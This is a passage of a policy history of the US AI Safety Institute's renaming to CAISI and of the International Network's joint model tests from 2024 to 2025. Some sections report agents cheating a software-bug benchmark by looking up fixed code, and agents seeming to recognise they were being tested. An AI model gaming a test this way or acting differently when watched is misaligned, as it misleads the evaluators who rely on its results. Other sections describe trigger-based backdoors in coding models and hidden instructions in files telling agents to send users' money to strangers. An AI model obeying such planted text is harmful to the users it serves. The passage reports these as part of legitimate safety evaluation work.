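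| Lead unclassified tests for national security risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | The same three risks, also under the memorandum |
| Develop guidelines on security and help industry with voluntary standards | Voluntary guidance on safety, misuse and synthetic content |
| Develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | The TRAINS taskforce, from November 2024 |
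| Assess adversaries' AI systems, the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition | No equivalent among its published tasks |
| Look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | No equivalent among its published tasks |
| Guard against burdensome foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of international standards | The aim of avoiding a patchwork of rules, pursued through the Network |

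Most of the technical work continued. Developers with new models would still go to the same office in NIST, which would test the models only by agreement and largely for the same dangers. CAISI's tests were to be unclassified, as in the division of work set out in Biden's memorandum.

The list is narrower in places. In October 2024, Biden had also asked for tests of whether models behave harmfully without human direction or can automate the development of other dangerous models. Lutnick mentioned neither. He introduced his three examples with "such as", so he did not exclude these subjects, but CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and a sceptical official could easily argue that a model escaping human control is not yet one. The list also omits synthetic content, the first topic on which the Network had raised money.

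The clearest additions to the mandate concern adversaries' own AI systems, which CAISI was to examine. US AISI had tested American models, and the TRAINS taskforce aimed to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. Lutnick named no country, but Reuters' sources had said in February that China's recent success in AI made American leadership on innovation more critical.

CAISI's mandate included looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. For instance, a foreign coding model might write sound code for months and insert a security weakness only when a file mentions a certain defence contractor. An ordinary benchmark would probably miss this because its questions would not include the trigger. Testers would have to try many likely triggers or study the model's internals.

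Such tests could be useful to the other members of the Network, whose citizens and companies can download the same Chinese models. They could also be awkward to share, because a finding that a Chinese model is insecure helps American companies sell theirs, and other governments would have good reason to check the method before relying on the result. The Network was designed for that kind of checking, but Lutnick's statement did not mention the Network, joint tests, allies or the role of chair that CAISI had just inherited.

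### The duty to guard against foreign regulation

CAISI is to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is also to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

CAISI's duty to oppose burdensome foreign rules resembles an earlier US aim. When the Network opened in November 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce hoped it would prevent a patchwork of governance that could hamper innovation. Both policies would spare American companies trouble in foreign markets, but the 2024 aim was narrower. In Gregory Allen's example, the European Union insists on a safety score of ten and the United States accepts five. The 2024 aim was only to agree on how to measure the score. An official with CAISI's instructions would also have to consider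 whether requiring a ten was "burdensome and unnecessary" and, if so, oppose it.

This was arguably a reversal. In San Francisco, the members had tried to agree only on methods and left each government to set its own limits. Seven months later, the US institute, which chaired the network, was instructed to resist some of those limits. The EU AI Office was the member most exposed to this change because it enforces the AI Act, which also binds American developers that offer their models in Europe. According to CSIS, Vance had already complained in Paris about two other European laws, on digital services and data protection. Attitudes to domestic regulation had changed too. Raimondo had said in 2024 that the United States probably needed to move beyond voluntary testing, whereas Lutnick wanted light regulation.

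The commercial motive predated the change of administration. Kelly had agreed with Allen about what conflicting rules would cost companies, and Biden had asked in his October 2024 memorandum for international norms close to American policy. That request was fairly similar to Lutnick's wish for the world to go "with our standards".

How new the institute's international role looks depends heavily on how it is described. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* calls the duty to oppose foreign rules a "new international focus", but it also reports that in 2024 US AISI was talking to allied nations about creating a level playing field for private companies operating globally.

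The evidence therefore suggests that the American motive did not change, but that other governments could expect less in return. Under Biden, American officials offered partners a share in the work and its benefits, and the common methods they sought would also have helped a Korean or French company selling abroad. Lutnick offered partners nothing. "Dominance" is also a stronger word than "leadership", because a country can lead a group in ways that benefit the other members, while dominance implies that somebody else gives way.

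A single press release is limited evidence. Lutnick was addressing American companies and voters, and an official who wanted to keep the Network going could easily justify it as a way to "represent U.S. interests internationally." The Network might be a good place to do so, since nine governments already met there to discuss how to test American models. But those governments would listen more warily after reading CAISI's instructions. A European official describing a possible test for the AI Act, for example, would know that the American representatives had been told to watch for burdensome rules.

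The goal for standards was harder to achieve through the Network. Formal international standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national delegations negotiate the text. AISI Japan's slides describe new work at ISO on how to certify AI systems. The Network could supply methods for such standards but had no power to adopt them. This may be why Lutnick made the Information Technology Laboratory, a much older part of NIST, jointly responsible for the standards work.

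### Views on whether the institute had changed

Carson, who had warned in February of a gift to China, welcomed the June announcement. In the ARI press release *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes him describing "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". As evidence, he cited CAISI's attention to security weaknesses, model evaluation and the risks of both domestic and foreign models. He attributed the continuity to bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry and the public.

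The duties support Carson's claim of continuity on testing. He also had a tactical reason to stress continuity, because his organisation wanted the administration to keep funding the work and would gain nothing by calling it a broken promise. ARI's release traces NIST's evaluation of frontier AI to Trump's first term. This exaggerates, since NIST had no institute for such work until November 2023, but it allowed Trump to regard the centre as partly his own. Carson did not discuss the international duty.

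In an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao argued that the institute's renaming marked "a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness (Carvao, 2025). He argued that the name a government gives an institution shows how it understands the institution's purpose.

Carvao's argument is strongest on the subjects that Lutnick left out and on the new duty abroad, but weaker on what came before. Kelly and Raimondo had defended safety as a route to innovation at almost every opportunity, and US AISI's public accountability was modest, since it had published less about its evaluations than the British institute. Carvao also reads too much into the name, since the administration had nearly kept "safety" in it.

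Four months before the renaming, Amit Elazari, who runs the policy intelligence company OpenPolicy, made what now looks like the best forecast. She told CyberScoop after the Paris summit that the administration would focus less on safety and governance and more on competitiveness and national security. She thought protections would still have a place where they served those goals, for instance by preventing the theft of intellectual property. Elazari welcomed the shift. Her description fits CAISI's mandate well, because the mandate kept the tests for cyberattacks and weapons and dropped the work with the weakest link to national security.

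A former senior Commerce official told Axios in February that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do no harm in the short term, but that it would be dangerous later if the government knew less about what the most powerful models can do. On that view, the institute's name mattered less than the number of skilled testers and their access to models. Carson likewise said that Congress still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority. The early signs on funding were mixed. MacKenzie wrote that the president's outline budget would maintain funding for AI research, while Axios reported that the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget.

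## The three joint tests and the US part in each, November 2024 to July 2025

The Network continued testing models while the US institute waited for its new mandate. Network members completed three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to compare their methods. The US institute led the first with the British and Singaporean institutes, made a small contribution to the second, and does not appear among the participants in the third.

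Developers have since moved on to far more capable models, so the scores are out of date. They are still useful evidence of how much a result can depend on who runs the test.

### The pilot exercise of November 2024

In October and November 2024, teams from the three leading institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta that anyone could download. They met weekly, recorded their choices, and discussed the preliminary findings with the other members. The results appeared in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, which NIST published for the San Francisco meeting.

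The teams used three public benchmarks. GSM8K tests primary school maths with word problems, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The members acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but easy tests were enough for their purpose, which was to find out whether three institutes would get the same results from the same model.

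On GSM8K, the Singaporean team's first score was 89.9 per cent, while the American team's was 96.4 and the British team's 94.8. All three teams used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before giving a final answer, and put eight worked examples in the prompt. The American and Singaporean examples were identical.

Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps with arithmetic, but it makes the output longer and harder to mark. Suppose a baker sells three trays of twelve rolls at $2 a roll. The model might write that 3 × 12 is 36 rolls, that 36 × 2 is 72, and that the baker earns $72. A marking program has to find the 72 in this text, a step known as parsing. If the program requires a bare number at the end and the model adds "in total", it may mark a correct answer as wrong.

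Testers also limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model can write. If the limit stops the model just after "36 rolls", the program will find the wrong number or none, even though the model was working toward the right one.

The three teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that differences in parsing and token limits had caused the gap. Correcting both raised Singapore's score to 96.2 per cent, which reduced the model's error rate from one problem in ten to about one in 26. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so about 83 of the model's apparent mistakes had been faults in the test.

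The corrected American and Singaporean scores differ by 0.2 points. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, about twice the difference chance would typically produce on a test of this length. A likely cause is that the British team used different worked examples, though the members did not give this explanation.

### Why the reading scores differed by nine points

SQuAD 2.0 gives the model a short passage and a question. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and a model that invents one is "hallucinating".

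The usual score for this benchmark is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the correct answer is "San Francisco Bay" and the model writes "near San Francisco Bay in California", three of its six words are right, so precision is 0.5. It includes all three words of the correct answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. When a question has no answer, the model scores 1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

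| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | Prompt used for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions |
| Singapore | 96.2% (first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions |

The teams deliberately varied their prompts to see how much this affected the scores. The US team spent extra time adjusting its prompts to get the best possible result, which testers call elicitation. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. The British and Singaporean prompts differed only in the four examples that the Singaporean team included, which probably explain most of the 4.2-point gap between those two teams.

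Part of the American advantage may have little to do with reading. In the example above, the model found the right place in the text but lost a third of the mark because its answer was too long. An instruction to copy only the shortest correct phrase would have raised its score to 1.

Nobody had made a mistake this time. How hard a tester should work to improve a model's performance depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform for busy staff may learn more from the British prompt. An institute that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs a prompt closer to the American one, because someone determined to misuse the model would also adjust the prompt, and a test without that adjustment would make the model look safer than it is.

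The three institutes were on friendly terms and used a public benchmark with known answers, but their scores for the same model still differed by more than nine points. This explains fairly well why they wanted common methods. If each of the three governments required an F1 score of 80 before its agencies could use a model to summarise documents, the American institute would approve this model and the other two would reject it. In July 2024 Kelly and Allen had discussed what it would cost companies if governments measured safety differently.

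The members discussed several remedies. Institutes could register their method before anyone has seen a result and agree on how to report negative findings. They could also publish the range of scores that different prompts produce instead of a single number. For Llama 3.1 on SQuAD 2.0, they would report a range of 73 to 83 and explain the spread.

Only the American team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans had written the worked examples in English for all fourteen languages, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. At an online round table, the members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests. The Network had many native speakers, and the next exercise focused on this subject.

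### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the members presented in Paris on 11 February. The exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

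*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), first published in June 2025, gives the full account. The institutes took 699 English prompts from three existing benchmarks and translated them into nine languages, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's staff ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia also ran them independently in Mandarin, and Japan in Japanese, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. A third language model, the "judge", then marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language marked it again. Where the two disagreed, the human verdict counted.

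Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, including in well-resourced languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. Vij and colleagues found that every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. They call this a slight lag, which is somewhat generous. If a model answers acceptably 90 per cent of the time in English and 78 per cent in another language, speakers of that language get more than twice as many unacceptable answers. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories and protection of intellectual property the strongest.

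The human reviewers also noticed that in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a flat refusal, which the reviewers attributed to politeness in those cultures. An automatic marker that checks for a warning or a plain "no" could misjudge both kinds of answer.

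In Paris the members reported that the judge model's scores had looked fairly similar across languages until human reviewers found discrepancies. These were largest in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The model was therefore least reliable in the languages where the institutes most needed it, since they had few human reviewers for most languages.

The exercise had other weaknesses. The reported results come from a single run in each language, although trial runs in English and Japanese had been consistent enough. Some translated prompts still contained English names, so they were not quite what a local user would type. Vij and colleagues thought testers should ideally rewrite each prompt for the culture instead of translating it, but conceded that this would make the prompts harder to compare.

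### The cybersecurity part and the American contribution

The Paris exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by the British institute, which tested Mistral Large on two benchmarks. One was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. The institute ran each task ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. The other was an internal French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the members tested "over 130,000 cybersecurity related prompts", but this figure counts ten attempts at each of about 13,000 prompts.

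Having learned from the November pilot, the members agreed on all the prompts for the cybersecurity tests in advance. They also used only the British institute's software, Inspect, so they did not have to reconcile logs afterwards. The pilot had used both Inspect and its Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot.

The members credited the United States only in the cybersecurity part. In the Paris edition, they thanked Australia, the United States, Singapore and the European Commission for "input and analysis". The Network also published an edition dated 10 February on the Singaporean institute's website, which credits only the United States and Singapore. The members did not specify what the Americans did. The Americans probably helped read the transcripts of the model's attempts, since members did that analysis together in Inspect.

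The full report by Vij and colleagues names nine participants and leaves out the United States. This is consistent with the Paris credit, because the report covers only the language tests, and no edition records an American contribution to those. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, later listed the same nine. The Forum is an industry body founded by American AI companies, and it had no reason to overlook an American role.

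### AI agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, which had to plan and use software tools to complete multi-step tasks. Korea AISI had expected the work to run from April to July 2025, so the US institute received its new name and mandate during the exercise. The members published the results on 17 July to accompany their meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

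Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as obtain a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but risky if done carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

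Good test material was scarce, so the institutes had to rewrite questions meant for chatbots ("how can I do this?") as instructions for agents ("do this for me"), and Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks. All the tools were simulated so that no agent could send real money or email.

UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, says this half had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The full report gives 156 tasks per language, or 1,404 in total. The languages were those of the Paris exercise, with Hindi in place of Cantonese and Malay.

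Two anonymous models served as agents. Averaged over the languages, the larger one passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent. Even jailbreaks, the worst category in the Paris exercise, had produced better results than the best of these. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but Seah and colleagues reasonably took it as a sign that safe behaviour is harder for agents than for chatbots.

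An agent with a pass rate of 23 per cent did not necessarily do harm in the other 77 per cent of cases. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in tasks that were merely risky, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. Because the score mixes danger with incompetence, several institutes wanted additional measures. The French team, for instance, proposed recording how often an agent that agreed to a harmful request managed to complete it.

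Some agents also appeared to recognise that they were being tested. One agent, asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, complied and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The reviewers counted at least seven such cases in English. Tests like these may not show how an agent would behave when it thinks the situation is real.

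### How far testers could trust an AI judge

Two further models judged the agents' work, and human reviewers checked it in each language. UK AISI reported that, on average, one judge disagreed with the human verdict in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent. In the full report, disagreement ranges from 15 to 36 per cent across languages for the better judge and from 23 to 41 per cent for the other. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

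These disagreement rates are worse than they look, because the agents passed only about 35 per cent of the tasks overall. A judge that marked every task as a failure would have disagreed with the human reviewers in roughly 35 per cent of cases. The better judge improved on this by about 12 points.

The judges mostly erred by being more lenient than people, although judges and people were both stricter in Mandarin. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed it as innocent. In another case, a judge recorded an "outright refusal" after noting that the agent had begun a harmful task. Leniency is the more dangerous error for a safety institute because it makes the agent seem safer than it is.

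Institutes use AI judges because human reviewers are slow and expensive. These results support using a judge to compare two models with scores as far apart as 46 and 23 per cent, but give little support for using one to compare two languages with scores a few points apart. The human marks were imperfect too. Reviewers disagreed about whether sending a doctor a patient's details with the name included was a leak. With 156 tasks per language, changing three verdicts moved a score by about 2 points.

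### The cybersecurity runs

The British institute led the other half, in which staff from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two downloadable models on hacking tasks. They reused Cybench's 40 tasks and added 79 from a benchmark called Intercode. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. The teams then varied one setting at a time to see which affected the results.

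Most settings had no measurable effect. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the tools made no significant difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model used its whole allowance on about 81 per cent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but a larger allowance only prolonged its failed attempts. In November, however, a token limit had lowered the Singaporean team's school maths score by several points. Testers evidently have to find, for each model and benchmark, the point at which more tokens stop helping, and the British institute recommended doing so before a full test.

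The number of attempts mattered more. On about half of the Intercode tasks, the two models succeeded in some of their ten attempts and failed in others, so one attempt per task would have given a result that depended partly on chance. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This casts some doubt on the reported results of the fraud and leakage tests, which rest on a single run.

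The published accounts differ on the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the full report, model E did worse at high temperatures and model F was unaffected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. The summary probably has the labels swapped, since the full report has the detailed results and a plausible reason for them: the testers had given model F two other settings that limit randomness.

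The teams also found faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, but the faults may have caused some of the failures.

### Whether nine or ten members took part

Seah and colleagues list nine participants in the third exercise, and the United States is not among them. The nine are Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. UK AISI's summary has the same list. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also has the same list, except that it counts the United Kingdom twice.

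Two other institutes give a different number. Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, a notice about the reports on the second and third exercises, puts the number of participating countries at ten. In January 2026 the Singaporean institute referred to its last joint test with "9 other members", which also makes ten.

The Japanese figure could be correct for the two exercises together, since the United States had supplied input and analysis to the second. That does not explain the Singaporean figure, which covers only the last test. Its writer may have used the size of the Network, which has ten members. Neither institute names the tenth participant, so the detailed lists are better evidence. They also record what each of the nine did, such as translating tasks, running tests or marking transcripts, and have no such entry for the United States.

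The United States was officially absent, but its institute, CAISI, had written some of the software behind the cybersecurity results. Seah and colleagues record in a footnote that the teams used a version of Cybench, and agents to go with it, that CAISI had created. The code was publicly available from NIST, so the teams could have used it without any American official taking part. The ten-member count may reflect CAISI's contribution, although nobody has said so.

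### Why the American part shrank

The United States may have had a smaller role in Paris for practical reasons. By then Singapore and Japan chaired the Network's work on testing, while the United States chaired the Network as a whole. The exercise also needed people who could read Telugu or Kiswahili, and the US institute could help less with that than Kenya's. On the other hand, Korea AISI's slides list the United States as one of four countries leading the joint tests in November 2024, along with Britain, Singapore and Japan, and by February those three were leading without it.

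These reasons are much weaker for the July test. Hacking tests don't require rare languages, Lutnick had just included cybersecurity among CAISI's duties, and CAISI had written suitable code. If its staff had wanted to join only one part of the exercise, the hacking tests were the obvious choice.

Political direction is therefore a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The American role shrank soon after Trump took office and disappeared around the time of the new mandate. In the same week of July, the United States was the only member that did not support the research agenda on synthetic content. Supporting that document would have taken almost no staff time, so a shortage of testers can't explain both omissions, but reluctance to put the American name on the Network's joint publications could. CAISI appears to have received no public instruction to stay out of the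 tests. American officials attended the Vancouver meeting, so the administration had not forbidden contact with the Network.

CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) later described CAISI's purpose in the Network in political terms, as furthering technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Translating prompts about fraud into Farsi does little for any of these aims. But the statement is from February 2026 and cannot prove what officials thought in spring 2025.

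Staff losses may have contributed, since the institute had lost its director and faced dismissals early in 2025, but no public record connects them with the tests. Size alone is a poor explanation. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists staff of about 30 at the Japanese institute in March 2026, about 60 each at CAISI and the EU AI Office, and about 200 at the British institute. The EU AI Office ran hacking tests in July and the Japanese institute marked transcripts, so a team of 60 could have done some of the work. However, CAISI may have been much smaller in the spring of 2025 than in March 2026.

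There is better evidence that the United States did its testing outside the Network. It already had a bilateral alternative, testing models before release with the British institute. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (November 2024) and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (December 2024) report these tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a description of the Claude work as "separate but complementary tests", so even these were less joint than they sound. Still, the two institutes could examine a leading company's model before its public release, while the Network worked mostly with models that anyone could download.

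CAISI also kept testing agents on its own. In one test, a benchmark of real software bugs, NIST found that some agents had cheated. The bugs came from public projects that had since fixed them, and agents with internet access looked up the newer code. The other members were studying this kind of problem with test methods together.

The United States also continued to cooperate on the most dangerous risks. In August 2025, a month after the Vancouver meeting, an international workshop on AI security took place in Livermore, California. In January 2026 the State Department organised a follow-up on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at the South Korean institute. Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) puts the attendance at about 30 Korean researchers and 11 Americans, who came from the State Department, two national laboratories and CAISI. The United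 States was evidently willing to send experts abroad to work on these risks with a single trusted partner.

None of this proves that bilateral work displaced the joint tests. The US institute had managed both in November 2024, when it was testing Claude with the British and Llama with the Network. Most likely, the new administration cared about national security testing and saw little benefit in the Network's exercises, so a small staff with a narrower mandate dropped those exercises first. This account combines all three explanations, but direct evidence supports only the American preference for other kinds of testing.

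### Joint tests since July 2025

The Network appears not to have run a fourth joint test. The Japanese institute's March 2026 report lists three, and the members' later meetings produced written guidance instead. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that after meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members planned to agree on further good practice, especially for agents, and it mentions no new test.

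Two members, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, did continue testing as a pair. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports their test of whether agents leak private data during ordinary office work when nobody is trying to trick them. Each institute ran three models through 11 scenarios ten times, for 660 runs between them. They tried to make the tasks more realistic than the July ones by using believable email addresses and having a second model play a sometimes frustrated customer.

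They also asked the judge to make narrow factual judgements instead of broad ones, such as whether an email contained a password rather than whether it contained sensitive information. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge on safety in 18 per cent of cases. The disagreement rates in July 2025 were higher, though the tasks and models were different.

The institutes still obtained very different scores. For the best of the three models, the Singaporean institute rated 57 per cent of the runs as fully safe and the Korean institute 35 per cent. This 22-point gap was more than twice the gap between the American and British reading scores in November 2024. The institutes had agreed on the scenarios and the main settings, but each had built its own software around the agents, and they attributed the gap in their scores to such differences in set-up.

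## The new name and the UK coordinator, July to December 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, days after the Network's members met in Vancouver. The plan listed many domestic tasks for CAISI but did not mention the Network. By the end of the year, Britain had replaced the United States as the Network's leader, and the members had removed "safety" from its name.

### What the AI Action Plan asked of CAISI

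AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the full text of the plan, lists more than a dozen recommended actions involving CAISI. Some repeat Lutnick's June mandate, but others are new. CAISI was to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. It would help the intelligence agencies follow foreign AI projects, and help the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It would also contribute to security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work.

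One of the domestic tasks closely resembled the Network's work. CAISI was to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare how they build evaluations. The administration did not suggest inviting foreign institutes.

In a separate chapter, the administration instructed the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It complained that too many international efforts had favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. The bodies it listed included the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. The instruction applied indirectly to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, but the administration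 did not assign CAISI any international task by name.

Leaving out the Network was not necessarily a sign of hostility. Biden's officials had also left it out of the relevant passages of their October 2024 memorandum, shortly before hosting its first meeting. The Trump administration also wrote that it supported "like-minded nations working together" on AI in line with shared values. The Network could be seen as such a group, since it had no Chinese member and made no rules. CAISI evidently came to see it that way. When it explained its participation in February 2026, it copied the plan's three aims word for word, but applied them to "technical AI practices" instead of the plan's "international AI governance approaches".

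Nine days after the Network's other members published their research agenda on synthetic content without American support, the administration used the plan to ask NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline, as part of an effort to keep fake evidence out of court. The administration was therefore willing to work on the subject. American officials may have objected to signing a joint document, or to the agenda's passages on inequality and public trust.

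### Two accounts of the San Diego meeting

The members met again in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. They held technical workshops and discussed good evaluation practice with researchers and companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. CAISI hosted the meeting. Yoo (2025) had reported in October, in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that Britain would co-host it, but neither government's later account mentions a joint host.

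The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as Network Coordinator. Its members would concentrate on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, based on a draft document they had seen. The British institute issued a statement the same day, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and a government press release followed on 9 December.

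This UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, matches the American account of February 2026 on where the members met and what they discussed, but differs on nearly everything else.

| Subject | UK government, December 2025 | CAISI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the Network | November 2024, no founder named | Founded by CAISI in November 2024 |
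| Host in San Diego | Not named | CAISI |
| The old name | Given, with a reason for the change | Not mentioned |
| Leadership | The UK as Network Coordinator | Not mentioned |
| Benefits | Public trust, adoption of AI, new jobs | Better measurement science, and practices that reflect American values |

The American account of the founding is less accurate than the British one. CAISI did not have that name until seven months after the San Francisco meeting, and eleven governments had agreed in Seoul on the idea of a network before CAISI's predecessor organised one. But British officials were selective too. Their press release did not mention that the United States had hosted the meeting or had ever led the group. Both governments had been similarly selective about each other in their 2024 announcements.

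CAISI also claimed some credit for the substance of the preliminary consensus from San Diego. It wrote that the consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including draft guidance on automated tests that it had recently released for comment. This claim to influence may have mattered more to the United States than a title.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, now called trust "a necessity", and his department linked it to adoption, jobs and business growth. Kelly had earlier made the same argument starting from safety, defending it as a way to win trust and so speed up adoption.

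### The end of the US chair

The one-year American chairmanship was due to end in November. In October, Kim Myung-joo, head of the South Korean institute, still expected Britain to take over. The change became public after the next meeting. These events look like an ordinary rotation.

Nothing public suggests that the United States gave up the chair early, and a government that wanted to be rid of the Network would be very unlikely to host its meeting. There is also no sign that American officials sought a second term. But the evidence for a rotation comes only from the Japanese institute's slides and Kim's interviews. No public document appears to record when the chairmanship ended, how the members chose Britain, or whether the Network still has a chair.

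It is also unclear why Britain became coordinator when the United States had been chair. UK officials presented the role and the new name as part of the same changes, and described the role only as "helping shape" work on rigorous measurement. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute, said the focus would be on supporting partners as they develop practical tests. The institute later wrote of the UK's role as coordinator "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term, and said it would lead the drafting of more detailed guidance on best practice.

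A chair usually presides over meetings and speaks for a group, while a coordinator arranges its work. In the Network the difference was probably small. As chair, the United States could not compel other members to act, and other members ran the working tracks. Britain has no published power to compel members either, but it does have a specific job, which the American chair never publicly had. Narayan treated the role as more than clerical, promising that Britain would "lead from the front".

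Calling Britain the coordinator rather than the chair may have made it easier for an administration that spoke of American "dominance" to belong to the group. This is only a guess, and the members may simply have wanted a title that described the work.

Kim had expected the United States to keep a larger role. In an interview published two days after Lutnick renamed the American institute, he interpreted the word "Center" in its new name as a sign that the United States meant to be the centre of the global network (Yoo 2025, *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network*). Six months later the United States had hosted the members again, but Britain had the formal lead.

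### How "safety" left the name

Britain had already dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a statement to Axios, he called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress" and said the government was concentrating on the most serious risks in order to protect the national security of Britain and its allies.

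Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that, besides changing its name, the institute declared that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Rachovitsa, a scholar of human rights law at the University of Nottingham, records in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" in the institute's public materials and that references to unequal outcomes disappeared.

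By the summer of 2025, the two countries that started the first safety institutes had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. At the Vancouver meeting in July, members discussed a proposal to rename the Network as well. Kim told Yoo that some members opposed the proposal and it failed. Rachovitsa quotes Kim as saying of British and American policy that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

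In December 2025 the members accepted a new name. Nobody has publicly identified the governments that objected in July or explained why they changed their minds.

#### The official reason

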